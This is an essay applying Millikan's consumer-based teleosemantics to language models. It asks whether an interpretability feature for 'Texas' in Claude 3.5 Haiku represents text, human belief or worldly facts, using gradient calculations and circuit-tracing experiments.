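# What Features in a Language Model Represent If Content Depends on the Consumer's Success

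## The question: what is a state inside a text predictor about?

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind that derive what a representation is about from the functions of the systems that make or use it. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau first emphasized use, in work from 1984 onwards. The standard examples are a frog that snaps at flies and a honey bee whose dance directs other bees to nectar. Philosophers have recently applied these theories to large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and learn mostly by predicting the next piece of text. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) asks whether patterns of activity in such a model represent "familiar entities like grapefruits and governments" or only words and syntactic structures. The answer is not obvious, because a text-trained model receives only words.

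### Content and misrepresentation

A belief that blossoms are forming is about blossoms, and it is true only if they are forming. Philosophers call what a state represents as true its content, and the content determines the condition under which the state is correct. A state that could never be wrong about blossoms would not be a belief about them, so a theory of content has to allow for misrepresentation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates two questions such a theory must answer, both of which matter for language models: why a state has any content at all, and why it has this content and no other.

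The simplest causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, leaves no room for error. Suppose Joan has a state that cats usually cause, and one evening a small fox causes it. We would normally say that Joan has mistaken the fox for a cat. But the fox is now one of the state's causes, so on this theory the state's content is "a cat or a small fox is present", and Joan is right. Replacing causation with correlation does not help, because a correlation, however weak, cannot be mistaken.

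Something with a function can fail to perform it. A pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why the gland counts as damaged. Teleosemantics relies on this difference between what a thing does and what it is for. Most of its defenders hold an etiological account, on which an item's function is roughly the effect for which past selection kept items of that kind. No designer has to intend the effect, and the account implies nothing about what morally ought to happen. Evolution is the usual source of functions, but several of these philosophers also accept functions that arise through learning, without which the theory would hardly apply to a trained network.

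### The stopping problem

Functions make error possible, but they don't settle how far out the content reaches. Suppose someone sees a chair across the room. Light bounces off the chair and enters the eye, cells in the retina fire in a pattern, and a visual state arises in the brain. That state correlates with the chair, the light and the retinal pattern, yet the person sees a solid object some distance away and walks over to sit on it. Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* makes the general claim that visual experiences represent the colour, shape and size of distant objects and do not, as a rule, represent properties of the incoming light or the retina. The stopping problem, also called the distal content problem, is to explain why the content is the chair and not a nearer link in the causal chain, such as the light, or a farther one, such as the factory that built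 the chair.

An appeal to function does not solve this by itself, as the philosopher Fred Dretske showed with an example about marine bacteria. Some of these bacteria cannot survive much oxygen. They carry tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which pull them toward magnetic north and so down into oxygen-poor sediment. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them upward to their death. If the magnetosome's function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, it has misrepresented them, but if its function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, it worked perfectly and the bacterium was unlucky. The history of selection does not obviously decide between these descriptions, because the magnetosome indicated the sediment by indicating the field, so selection favoured both.

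Millikan's solution is that a state is about whatever had to be the case for its consumer, the mechanism that uses the state, to succeed in the way that kept such mechanisms in existence. The consumer of a frog's visual signal is the mechanism that shoots out its tongue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the argument, the signal is about food because food feeds the frog, while retinal images and reflected light do not.

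### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers, with a numerical weight on every connection between them. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "statistical" might split into "stat" and "istical". Given some text, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which the model might give "be" the highest probability. To produce longer text, a program picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

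The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that is initially the same wherever the token occurs. Each layer reads the vectors, computes something from them and adds the results back, so the vector at each position is a running sum. Attention components carry information between positions, which allows the vector at "it" to pick up which noun "it" refers to. Other components work on one position at a time. After the last layer, the prediction head turns the final vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token. The earlier layers affect that prediction only through this vector.

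Training sets the weights. In pre-training, engineers run the network over text from websites, books and other sources, often trillions of words in total. At each point an algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next. The loss measures how badly the network predicted that token, and the algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the token more probable in that context. Nothing in this procedure checks the text against the world, so pre-training does nothing to discourage a false continuation when it is the most likely one, as Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*

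A pre-trained network is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Post-training turns it into a usable chatbot. Developers first train the network on sample conversations. Then people rank alternative answers by criteria such as helpfulness and honesty, and a separate network learns to predict their rankings. Developers use its scores to further adjust the original network's weights. They also train many recent models on problems whose answers a program can check.

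Researchers who study the insides of these networks look for features, which are directions or patterns in the internal activity that respond to some property of the input and affect later computation. A feature may respond to a particular word or to something more abstract, such as the sentiment of a passage. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the source of the main example below, acknowledges that its notion of a feature is still fuzzy. Millière and Buckner observe that when people in machine learning say a feature "represents" something, they often mean only that a pattern of activity correlates with something in the input. Joan's state "represents" foxes in this weak sense, but such a correlation doesn't answer the philosophical question of what the state is about.

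### What the Texas feature could be about

Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin". A person would reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, although the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers found a group of features between input and output, the Texas feature for short, that seems to stand for the middle step. When they replaced it with the corresponding features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also uses a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips the middle step.

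There is similar evidence from other models. *MicroLens* (2026) reports the same swap with the same result in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small model from Google, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces the Texas step to single neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), researchers wrote 100 questions of this form, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country, and found features for the middle step in 99 of them.

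So there is good evidence that the feature exists and that the answer depends on it. It is harder to say what the feature is about, for the same reason as in the chair example. Dallas is in Texas, so people believe that it is and write accordingly. As a result, "Dallas" appears near "Texas" and "Austin" across millions of pages. The model is exposed only to these patterns in text, but the feature also correlates with the fact about Dallas and with what people believe and write about it.

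Telling the candidates apart requires a case in which one link changes without the others. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków while most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that still answers "Warsaw" then succeeds as a predictor of text but fails as a source on geography. In a similar case, a court transfers Dallas to Oklahoma after the model's training, and for a week hardly anyone hears of it. The news then spreads and everyone accepts it, but writers keep to their old phrases out of habit. The Texas feature activates on the Dallas sentence throughout, and whether it is mistaken depends on its content.

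| Answer | What the feature says is so | The transfer is still unknown | People know, but write as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual content | Tokens that go with "Texas" tend to follow text like this | Correct | Correct |
| Content about human belief | People hold that the state in question is Texas | Correct | Mistaken |
| Worldly content | The state in question is Texas | Mistaken | Mistaken |
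| No determinate content | Nothing settles which of the above | No fact of the matter | No fact of the matter |
| No content at all | Nothing | Neither correct nor mistaken | Neither correct nor mistaken |

The view that these states are about text has support within Millikan's own tradition. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a consumer-based theory to one algorithm for producing word embeddings, a simpler technique that gives each word a vector, and concludes that the descriptive contents of these vectors are facts about the contexts in which words appear. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues similarly that the features of pre-trained language models represent statistics of co-occurrence, and that later fine-tuning redirects them toward human beliefs. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that because the training text comes from people, models copy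 the compressed picture of the world that people reason with, not the physical world itself. But that claim concerns what the model's inner variables resemble, and a teleosemanticist would still want to know which resemblance made a difference in training.

In support of worldly content, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models satisfy key conditions from several rival theories of representation, including teleosemantics. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) grant that predicting the next token is a function internal to language, and they rest their case for worldly content mainly on post-training, where human raters reward answers for being true. They add that content in this sense does not require the model to understand anything. The same caution applies to every row of the table, since a bee's dance, for example,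 can be wrong about the nectar whether or not bees understand anything.

The verdict that the feature has no determinate content arises from the same problem as the magnetosome case. In the training text, geography, belief and wording agree nearly all the time, so training that favoured a response to one of them favoured a response to all three. If nothing else in the training history distinguishes them, further research could not discover which one the feature is about, because there is no fact of the matter.

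The last row gives a more radical view, on which the Texas feature only passes influence along and isn't supposed to correspond to anything. The California swap cannot refute this view. Millière and Buckner point out that such interventions show that a state carries information and affects the output, which would also be true of a mere causal intermediary. Only a theory of what the state is *supposed* to correspond to can distinguish a representation from a mere intermediary. A related claim, that *the outputs of llms are meaningless*, is about the words a model produces and the intentions that meaningful speech may require, so someone could accept it and still think the features have content.

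A language model takes in text, puts out text, and is trained only to predict text, but it doesn't follow that its internal states are about text. Millière and Buckner warn against a similar inference, which treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. A frog's eye receives only light, yet Millikan's rule makes the frog's state about food, because food kept frogs alive. The model may have no counterpart to the food. In pre-training, a mechanism is preserved or changed according to the match between a probability and the next token, which is more text. Perhaps a mechanism that reads the Texas feature improved that match during training only because Dallas really is in Texas, or perhaps it was enough that people write as if it were. It is therefore unclear whether Millikan's rule makes the model's states about anything beyond text.

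## How a consumer's success fixes content in Millikan's theory

Millikan set out her theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), condensed it in "Biosemantics" (1989), and developed it further in *Varieties of Meaning* (2004) and *Beyond Concepts* (2017). In its short version, a state is about whatever had to be the case for its consumer to succeed. That is too loose to apply to a language model, because many things have to be the case for any consumer to succeed. The full theory uses a few technical terms to narrow them down.

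### Proper functions

A proper function is, roughly, something that earlier items of a kind did and that explains why items of that kind still exist. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) describes two ways an item can have one. First, it can be a copy of earlier items that did a certain thing, and exist partly because they did it. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped it and so helped spread the genes for hearts. Second, an item can get a derived proper function from the device that made it, if that device has a function of its own and normally performs it by making items of this sort.

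Derived functions let the theory cover things that have never existed before. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) gives the example of a chameleon, whose skin rearranges its pigment to match the surroundings. The resulting pattern may be one that no chameleon has had before, but it has the function of hiding the animal, because that is what the pigment mechanism is for. A belief that persimmons cure mumps has proper functions for the same reason, even if it is false and nobody has held it before.

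Because an item's function depends on its history, something can work perfectly and still lack a function. Suppose scattered molecules came together by chance to form an exact double of a living person. Millikan accepts that the double's heart would have no function and that its scratching would have no purpose. Many people find this hard to believe. She replies that she is offering a theoretical definition of function, like the chemist's definition of water, rather than an analysis of the everyday concept. Her definition describes what underlies the actual cases in which we say that things have functions, and those cases have always involved a suitable history.

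Two mechanisms that behave identically today could differ in what their states represent if past success preserved them for different effects. We therefore cannot determine what a network's features represent just by inspecting it after training. We also need to know why training kept the mechanisms that read those features.

The history can be one of learning. According to *The Language* (2014), Millikan's definition includes learned behaviours, customs and even words, and social selection stabilises their functions much as natural selection stabilises those of bee dances. If an animal repeats a movement because it brought food before, each new performance copies earlier ones and exists because they worked. Learning inside a nervous system is a harder case, since it can strengthen one connection and weaken another without copying anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,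 Justin Garson proposes that keeping some items and losing others should count as selection even where nothing is copied. Network training looks more like strengthening and weakening connections than like breeding, so his proposal offers one way to give the parts of a language model proper functions.

### Producers, consumers and Normal conditions

On Millikan's theory, every representation has a producer, whose function is to make it, and a consumer, whose function is to respond to it. Evolution or learning has shaped the two to work together. They can be separate animals. When a beaver notices danger, it (the producer) slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers (the consumers) dive for cover. They can also be parts of one animal. In a frog, the visual system produces the signal that the tongue mechanism consumes. As *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains, this arrangement separates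 representations from natural signs such as tree rings, which correlate with a tree's age but aren't a message for anything.

The partnership does not have to work often. The eyeblink reflex may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye, yet animals have it because of those few occasions. Tail slaps could be similar. An unnecessary dive wastes some energy, but a beaver that ignores a real predator may die, so the signal could be worth having even if most slaps were false alarms. The slap would still be about danger, because content on this theory does not depend on what usually accompanies a signal.

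Millikan writes "Normal" with a capital letter to distinguish it from "average". A Normal condition is one that we must mention to explain how a mechanism performed its function on the past occasions that kept it in existence. She argues in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that we cannot identify these conditions by averaging. Suppose that someone threw every mouse except Amos into outer space. The average conditions for mice would now be those of space, where mice are mainly disposed to explode. We could not learn from this what Amos's behaviour is for. The relevant conditions are those in which earlier mice lived when their dispositions helped them to survive.

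The word "Normal" also excludes lucky successes. A frog may shoot its tongue at a worthless pellet and catch a fly that happens to cross the tongue's path. The tongue mechanism has then supplied food, although the signal matched nothing edible when it occurred. Correspondence is required for success in the Normal way, rather than for every success. The Normal way is how such mechanisms generally succeeded when success preserved them.

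### The mapping rule

Representations belong to families whose members vary. Tail slaps differ in time and place, and each must correspond to danger at its own time and place for diving to help. Millikan calls such a systematic correspondence a mapping rule. The honeybee's dance follows a more elaborate rule. The angle of the dance to the vertical corresponds to the angle between the nectar and the sun, and the waggle run, the vigorous middle part of the dance, corresponds to the distance. If the dance turns by ten degrees, so does the direction it represents.

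Such a rule can give content to signals that no animal has ever produced. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, imagines that by chance no bee has ever danced at 84 degrees. A dance at that angle would still represent nectar 84 degrees from the sun, because the dance mechanism has the function of sending bees in whatever direction the rule gives.

He also uses invented numbers to show how the consumer's behaviour selects the mapping rule. Suppose that bees fly 300 metres after watching a dance of one waggle, 150 metres after two waggles and 100 metres after three. These dances helped bees survive when there was nectar at those distances, so the dances represent those distances. But suppose the watching bees had instead flown 75 metres after one waggle, 300 after two and 60 after three. The dances would then have been useful when nectar lay at these new distances, and this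 disorderly list would have been the mapping rule, provided that the dancers' signals matched the nectar often enough. The list's only drawback is that it has no pattern to extend to new dances.

Millikan sometimes writes as if the correspondence itself made a representation be about something, and functions explained only how it can go wrong. Shea argues that this gets things backwards, because correspondences are too easy to find. In a music class with as many parents as children, pairing each child with its own parent gives a perfect one-to-one correspondence, but so does pairing them at random. The bee's rule is special because a real relation between dances and nectar explains why the bees' flights succeeded. I think Shea is right. Showing that a language model's features for US states mirror the map of the United States would not show that they are about those states. The match would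 also have to explain the success of whatever uses the features.

### Why the frog's signal is about food

The function of the frog's tongue mechanism is to supply food, because that is how earlier tongue mechanisms helped frogs survive and breed. We find the signal's content by looking at past occasions when a signal led to a strike and the strike led to a meal, and asking how the strike produced the meal. It did so because there was food where the tongue went. The signal's content is therefore that there is frog food here now.

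Light and a retinal image were present on those occasions too, but neither is the content, because the food is what makes the strike yield a meal. Suppose a fault in the visual system sets off the signal in complete darkness, and a fly happens to be sitting where the tongue lands. The frog eats, with no light and no image of the fly. Now suppose that a pellet reflects exactly the light that a fly would. The retina receives its usual image, but the frog gets nothing to eat. Light helps explain how the signal came to match the food, because it enables the *producer* to send the signal when food is there.

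The same test rules out the content "something small, dark and moving", since the pellet could be all of these. Karen Neander, who defends a rival version of teleosemantics, disagrees. She argues that selection cannot have favoured the frog's visual system for responding to nutritional value, because the system cannot detect it. On her view the signal is about a small, dark, moving thing, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly. She adds that this fits vision science, according to which perception represents the surface features of objects before anything deeper. On her theory the signal is still about the object rather than the light on the retina, because the visual system responded to light as a means of responding to the object. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* discusses the same dispute for dragonflies, which have neurons that fire only when a target of the right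 size moves in the right direction.

Millikan replies that a state can represent a property that does not cause it. Otherwise a tortoise could never represent that there is food in a certain direction, because being nutritious is invisible. Some critics, including Pietroski with his example of imaginary creatures called the kimu, object that the resulting contents are too remote from what an animal can detect. The same disagreement arises for language models, which can detect only tokens.

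### Success, payoff and the condition that explains success

On each occasion that matters to the theory, the consumer succeeds, and the success has a benefit that helps to preserve such consumers. The content is the condition that explains the success, not the success itself or its benefit.

| Consumer | Success | Payoff | Condition that explains the success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frog's tongue mechanism | The frog eats | More descendants | Food was where the tongue struck |
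| Beavers near the slap | They escape | More descendants | Danger was near |
| Bees watching the dance | They reach nectar | More descendants | Nectar was at the place given by the mapping rule |

The success and the condition are easy to confuse in the frog's case because both involve food. They differ more clearly in the beaver's case, where success is reaching safety but the slap is about danger. The benefit cannot be the content either, or all three signals would mean the same thing.

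Beliefs work in the same way. In Millikan's example from *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, someone believes that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. The person might use this belief to stay dry or to work out whether Susan returned the umbrella. For the belief to help with either task by good design and not by accident, there has to be an umbrella in the closet.

For a mechanism inside a language model, success would presumably be a good prediction, and training would keep the mechanism because it lowers the loss. The content is whatever condition explains the good predictions, not the predictions themselves or the fact that training keeps the mechanism.

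### The most proximate Normal explanation

An explanation can go back as far as we like. The frog ate because a fly was there, and the fly was there because its larva had hatched in a nearby pond. Without some limit, the frog's signal might be about the pond. Millikan sets a limit in a passage from her 1984 book that Shea quotes. She says the fact that a belief maps onto the world by a definite rule must be part of the "most proximate Normal explanation" of how its interpreter (its consumer) performed properly.

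In the frog's case, the most proximate explanation is that the tongue struck a place where there was food. The fly's history explains why food was there, and the workings of the eye explain why the signal came at the right moment. Both belong to a fuller explanation, but neither is needed to explain how the strike produced a meal. The restriction to the most proximate explanation therefore excludes both the pond, which is farther away than the fly, and the retina, which is nearer.

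By "proximate," Millikan means close to the consumer's performance, whereas philosophers discussing the stopping problem call light and retinal images "proximal" because they are close to the sense organs. The frog's tongue acts where the fly is, so the explanation closest to its performance involves something at a distance from the eye. What the Texas feature represents depends largely on whether the most proximate explanation of a good prediction ever involves Texas or only ever involves the text.

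### Signals that describe and direct at once

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe observed that a grocery list can tell someone what to buy or record what they have bought. If the list and the bag disagree, the mistake is in the bag when the list is an instruction, and in the list when it is a record. Millikan calls representations like the shopping list directive. Their function is to guide a consumer to bring something about, and that outcome is their content. Inventories and beliefs are descriptive, and the rule about the conditions that explain a consumer's success applies to them.

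Many simple signals both describe and direct. Millikan calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways. A hen's food call has the function of bringing her chicks to her to eat, and it can do them good in the Normal way only if there is food. So the call directs the chicks to come and eat, and it also describes food as being there. It presumably leads straight to action, without the chicks forming a belief about food, recalling that they want to eat and then drawing a conclusion. For this reason Millikan regards such signals as more primitive than beliefs and desires, which are useless to an animal that cannot combine them.

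The bee's dance is another case, since it represents both where the nectar is and where to go. A bee ignores a dance that points to a place where it has previously found a large body of water, which is evidence that the dance first leads the bee to mark the place on an inner map. But Millikan argues that if the bee only ever uses the mark to fly there and collect nectar, the mark itself is a pushmi-pullyu representation.

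A feature in a language model might also have both kinds of content. The Texas feature pushes the model toward answering "Austin". That could be its function, and it could also describe the state in question as Texas. If Dallas moved to Oklahoma, only the descriptive content could make the feature mistaken.

### Oxygen, infected flies and crows

Whenever a strike at a fly helped a frog survive, there was also enough oxygen in the air and gravity had about its usual strength. This raises the question of whether the frog's signal also represents that the air is more than 18% oxygen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several interpreters answer that only conditions specific to the signal can be part of its content. Food in a particular place meets this requirement, whereas oxygen is normally present whether or not the signal occurs.

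This answer seems adequate for the frog, and it also makes the worldly reading of the Texas feature more precise. Dallas was in Texas throughout the model's training, whether or not the feature was active, so that fact is like the oxygen. But the state a passage concerned varied. If the feature has worldly content at all, "the state in question is Texas" is a better candidate than "Dallas is in Texas".

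A harder objection concerns conditions that do vary. An infected fly may make the frog ill, and a nearby crow may eat the frog while the frog eats the fly. Past strikes helped frogs only when neither happened. Neander argues that on Millikan's theory the signal must therefore mean something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby", with further clauses for everything else that can go wrong, which is not a believable account of what a frog sees.

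Millikan replies by appealing to the producer of the signal, the visual system. The signal could have such a specific content only if the visual system had the function of making signals that match that specific state of affairs. For that, the system would have to be sensitive to light patterns, or other states close to the eye, that carry information about infection and crows. Millikan holds that there are none, so the content doesn't include infection or crows.

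The reply is plausible for the crow but less so for the infection. If most flies are healthy, a dark moving speck is nearly as good a sign of uninfected food as it is of food. Millikan needs a notion of information on which the speck carries information about food but none about infection, and correlation alone won't provide one. Manolo Martínez has also criticised the reply, and the Encyclopedia leaves open whether it fits Millikan's original statements of the theory.

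In Millikan's theory, the producer of a representation matters as well as its consumer. *Beyond Concepts* argues that a representation produced in the Normal way always carries natural information about its content, so the producer's sensitivity to the world matters. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016), by contrast, says that the behaviour of the vervet monkeys that respond to an alarm call determines the call's truth conditions. Many readers have attributed the same view to Millikan, and parts of her early work invite that reading, but she rejects it. For a language model, then, we need to do more than find the mechanism that reads a feature and ask what condition explains its success. The mechanism that produces the feature must also be able to pick up information about that condition from text.

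## Which parts of a language model could be the consumer

On Millikan's theory, the Texas feature has a consumer only if some part of the model responds to the feature, needs the feature to match something in order to succeed, and came to work with the feature's producer through training. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that a state's content depends partly on the subsystems that use it, and that we therefore have to study a language model's mechanisms to learn what it represents. The three obvious candidates for the consumer are the loss, the prediction head, and the layers between the feature and the head.

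### The loss selects but does not consume

The loss is a poor candidate for the consumer, even though training set each weight according to its effect on the loss. No feature enters the calculation of the loss directly, so two networks with entirely different features would have the same loss if they gave the same probabilities. The Texas feature also affects a finished chatbot's answer to a question about Dallas, when there is no actual next token to compare with and nothing computes a loss.

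The loss has the same role in a language model as survival and reproduction have in the frog's history. They explain why frogs still have the tongue mechanism, but only the mechanism responds to the visual signal. Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) lists learning with feedback alongside natural selection as a process that can give a system functions. Williams applies this idea to pre-training, where the loss supplies the feedback. On this view, the loss helps give other parts of the network their functions, and one of those parts may be a consumer.

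The training algorithm responds to features, but its success does not depend on whether they match anything. It works backwards from the loss through the whole network, using each feature's strength on the training text to calculate how changing each weight would alter the loss. It does this just as well at the start of training, when the features are useless. Training also did not fit the algorithm to the features, since engineers wrote it before the features existed.

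### How the prediction head reads a feature

The prediction head takes the network's final vector, $h$, as its input. It holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and these rows together form the unembedding matrix, $W_U$. Multiplying the matrix by the final vector gives every token a score, called its logit:

$$z = W_U h$$

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

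$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

Here $v$ is any token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the token that actually came next was $t$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_t$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.69 if the network gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, and about 0.11 if it gave 0.9.

The head can be as simple as in these formulas. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) describes a small model of an artificial language with 48 token types. The model's head has no additional layers, and its matrix also turns tokens into vectors at the input.

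Suppose that a feature with strength $a$ adds $a$ times a fixed vector $d$ to the final vector. It then adds $a u_v$ to the logit of token $v$, where $u_v$ is the product of $d$ and that token's row in the matrix. A feature with a large positive $u$ for "Austin" makes "Austin" more probable, other things being equal. (Real models rescale the final vector before the head reads it, so one feature's effect depends somewhat on the others. The calculation below ignores this.)

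The head therefore responds to features. Training set its weights, and its function is presumably to give a high probability to the token that comes next. It performs this function only if the features it reads are suitable, so it could be the consumer.

### How one text strengthens or weakens a feature

We can see what training preserves a feature for by measuring how the loss would change if the feature were slightly stronger. This is the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature's strength, $a$. Training strengthens the feature when the gradient is negative, because a stronger feature would lower the loss, and weakens it when the gradient is positive.

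Substituting the softmax formula into the loss gives

$$L = -z_t + \log \sum_w e^{z_w}$$

The derivative of this with respect to the logit $z_v$ is $p_v - y_v$, where $y_v$ is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for every other token. A small increase in $a$ raises each logit by $u_v$ times that increase. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \sum_v (p_v - y_v)\,u_v$$

The $p_v u_v$ terms add up to the feature's average effect on the logits, weighted by the model's probabilities. The $y_v u_v$ terms add up to its effect on the actual token's logit. Training therefore strengthens a feature when its effect on the actual token's logit is greater than this weighted average.

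Suppose that only three tokens could complete the Dallas sentence, with the values shown here:

| Token | Probability $p$ | Feature's effect $u$ | Term if the text says "Austin" | Term if the text says "Houston" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.5 | 2 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Houston | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.15 | −0.35 |
| Sacramento | 0.2 | −1 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| **Gradient (sum)** | | | **−1.05** | **+0.45** |

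If the text says "Austin", the gradient is −1.05 and training strengthens the feature. With a step size of 0.1, its strength would rise by 0.105, which would raise the probability of "Austin" from 0.5 to about 0.55. If the text instead says "Houston", perhaps because a character in a story gets the answer wrong, the gradient is +0.45 and training weakens the feature, even though Austin is the capital of Texas. Defenders of textual content can cite this result as important evidence for their view.

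Training on one text changes the weights only slightly, so what happens to the feature depends on many texts. If 80% of similar passages continue with "Austin", 15% with "Houston" and 5% with "Sacramento", the average gradient is −0.675, so the feature gets stronger. The average gradient reaches zero once the feature's average effect is the same whether we weight the tokens by the model's probabilities or by how often they occur.

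Training directly changes only the weights. The activation on a text is gone once the network has processed it, but the weights that produced it remain, and adjusting them makes the feature stronger or weaker in similar contexts later. Derived proper functions, which Millikan introduced for cases like the chameleon's skin pattern, fit this well. The weights have a history of success and failure, and an activation on a sentence nobody has written before can derive its function from them.

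### How attention gives a feature later readers

The formula above covers only a feature that goes straight to the head at its own position. Attention also lets components at later positions read the feature. If the Texas feature is active at "Dallas", it can influence predictions several words later.

The total loss on a text combines the losses from the predictions at every position. If $a_i$ is the feature's strength at position $i$ and $L_j$ is the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, the gradient of the summed loss is

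$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{total}}}{\partial a_i} = \sum_{j \geq i} \frac{\partial L_j}{\partial a_i}$$

In "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model predicts "is" at "Dallas", and Dallas's state hardly matters for that prediction. But a Texas feature at "Dallas" can help the model predict "Austin" one position later, and training can preserve the feature for that reason.

Such delayed effects are common. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 web documents. For each token the model had to predict, they found the neuron in each layer that contributed most to its logit. More than half the time, the top neuron in the first layer was at an earlier position than the one where the model made the prediction. This happened less often in later layers.

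### Tracing which parts read which features

The formulas show that later parts of a network can read a feature, but experiments are needed to find out which parts do. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that Anthropic used on the Dallas sentence. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a substitute for some of the model's components. The substitute is built from features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the running sum at one layer and can write to every later layer. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and they draw the result as an attribution graph. A teleosemanticist can use this graph to identify possible producers and consumers.

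In the graph for the Dallas sentence, features for "Dallas" activate the Texas feature. Features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital". The Texas feature and the "say a capital" group both promote a group labelled "say Austin", which raises the logit of "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues checked this picture by suppressing groups of features in the original model:

- When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened, but "say a capital" hardly changed. The model named other state capitals.
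- When they suppressed the "capital" features, "say a capital" and "say Austin" weakened, but the Texas feature hardly changed.
- When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

This is good evidence that later layers respond to the Texas feature and combine it with other information. These layers are better candidates than the head for the feature's main consumer, because the step from a state to its capital happens before the head receives its input.

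In the experiment in which California replaced Texas, the researchers took the California features from a matching sentence about Oakland and inserted them into the Dallas sentence. They also tried features for places that are not US states, and these sometimes changed the answer too, but only when the researchers inserted them more strongly. Perhaps the later layers are set up to read a family of signals for states, much as the bees that watch a dance respond to a family of dances.

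Williams describes another example of a mechanism that treats a whole family of signals alike, from an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. A model had to name the capital of Poland. At certain layers, it added a vector to its internal state that changed the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers inserted the same vector while the model was processing China, it tended to produce "Beijing". The insertion had no effect in 37% of cases.

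Williams points out that such experiments establish only causal sensitivity, which means that later processing depends on the internal state. This matters because an internal state represents nothing if no process in the system responds to it. For example, slight differences in colour between the neurons in someone's brain might happen to mirror something outside, but they would not represent it if nothing in the brain responded to them. But establishing causal sensitivity does not show which correspondence explains the system's success.

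### A rhyme planned in advance

The clearest case of a consumer at a later position comes from poetry. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

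The researchers then suppressed these features and inserted one for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the probability of the last word only when they intervened at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined, and suggest that either the model does not always plan or their method misses some of the features.

The first word after the line break is "His", and a feature for "rabbit" presumably does little to help predict it. If the consumer were always the head at the feature's own position, the "rabbit" feature would have almost no use. Its main consumers must be components at later positions, which read it through attention when the model predicts the line's last word. The feature also looks more directive than descriptive, because its function seems to be to make the line end in "rabbit".

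### How far to trust the graphs

These experiments have limits. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Ameisen and colleagues' best substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved from one position to another but not why.

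An arrow in an attribution graph also doesn't prove that one feature reads another, because the graph assumes that the same features stay active after an intervention. In reality, some switch on and others switch off, as Li (2026) notes in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*. Li turned off single features in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and compared the predicted changes in the next layer's features with the real ones. The graph's median error was 74% of the true change. Allowing features to switch on and off reduced this to 12%, but made the graph worse at predicting the change in the model's output on a grammar task.

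An arrow is therefore a hypothesis about a consumer that we can test by intervening in the original model. The Dallas result holds up well under this test, because the interventions changed the original model's answers in the expected ways.

### What activates a feature and what it does

Researchers can label a feature by what activates it or by what it does to the output. The label "Texas" comes mainly from the texts on which the feature is active, whereas "say Austin" describes an effect. Later work has made this distinction more systematic. For each feature, Arora and colleagues calculate how much each earlier token contributes to its activity and how much the feature contributes to each likely next token. Their program groups features together only if they are similar in both respects. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses a language model to sort features, and the model's instructions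 also allow groups labelled "suppress X", which are defined by an effect.

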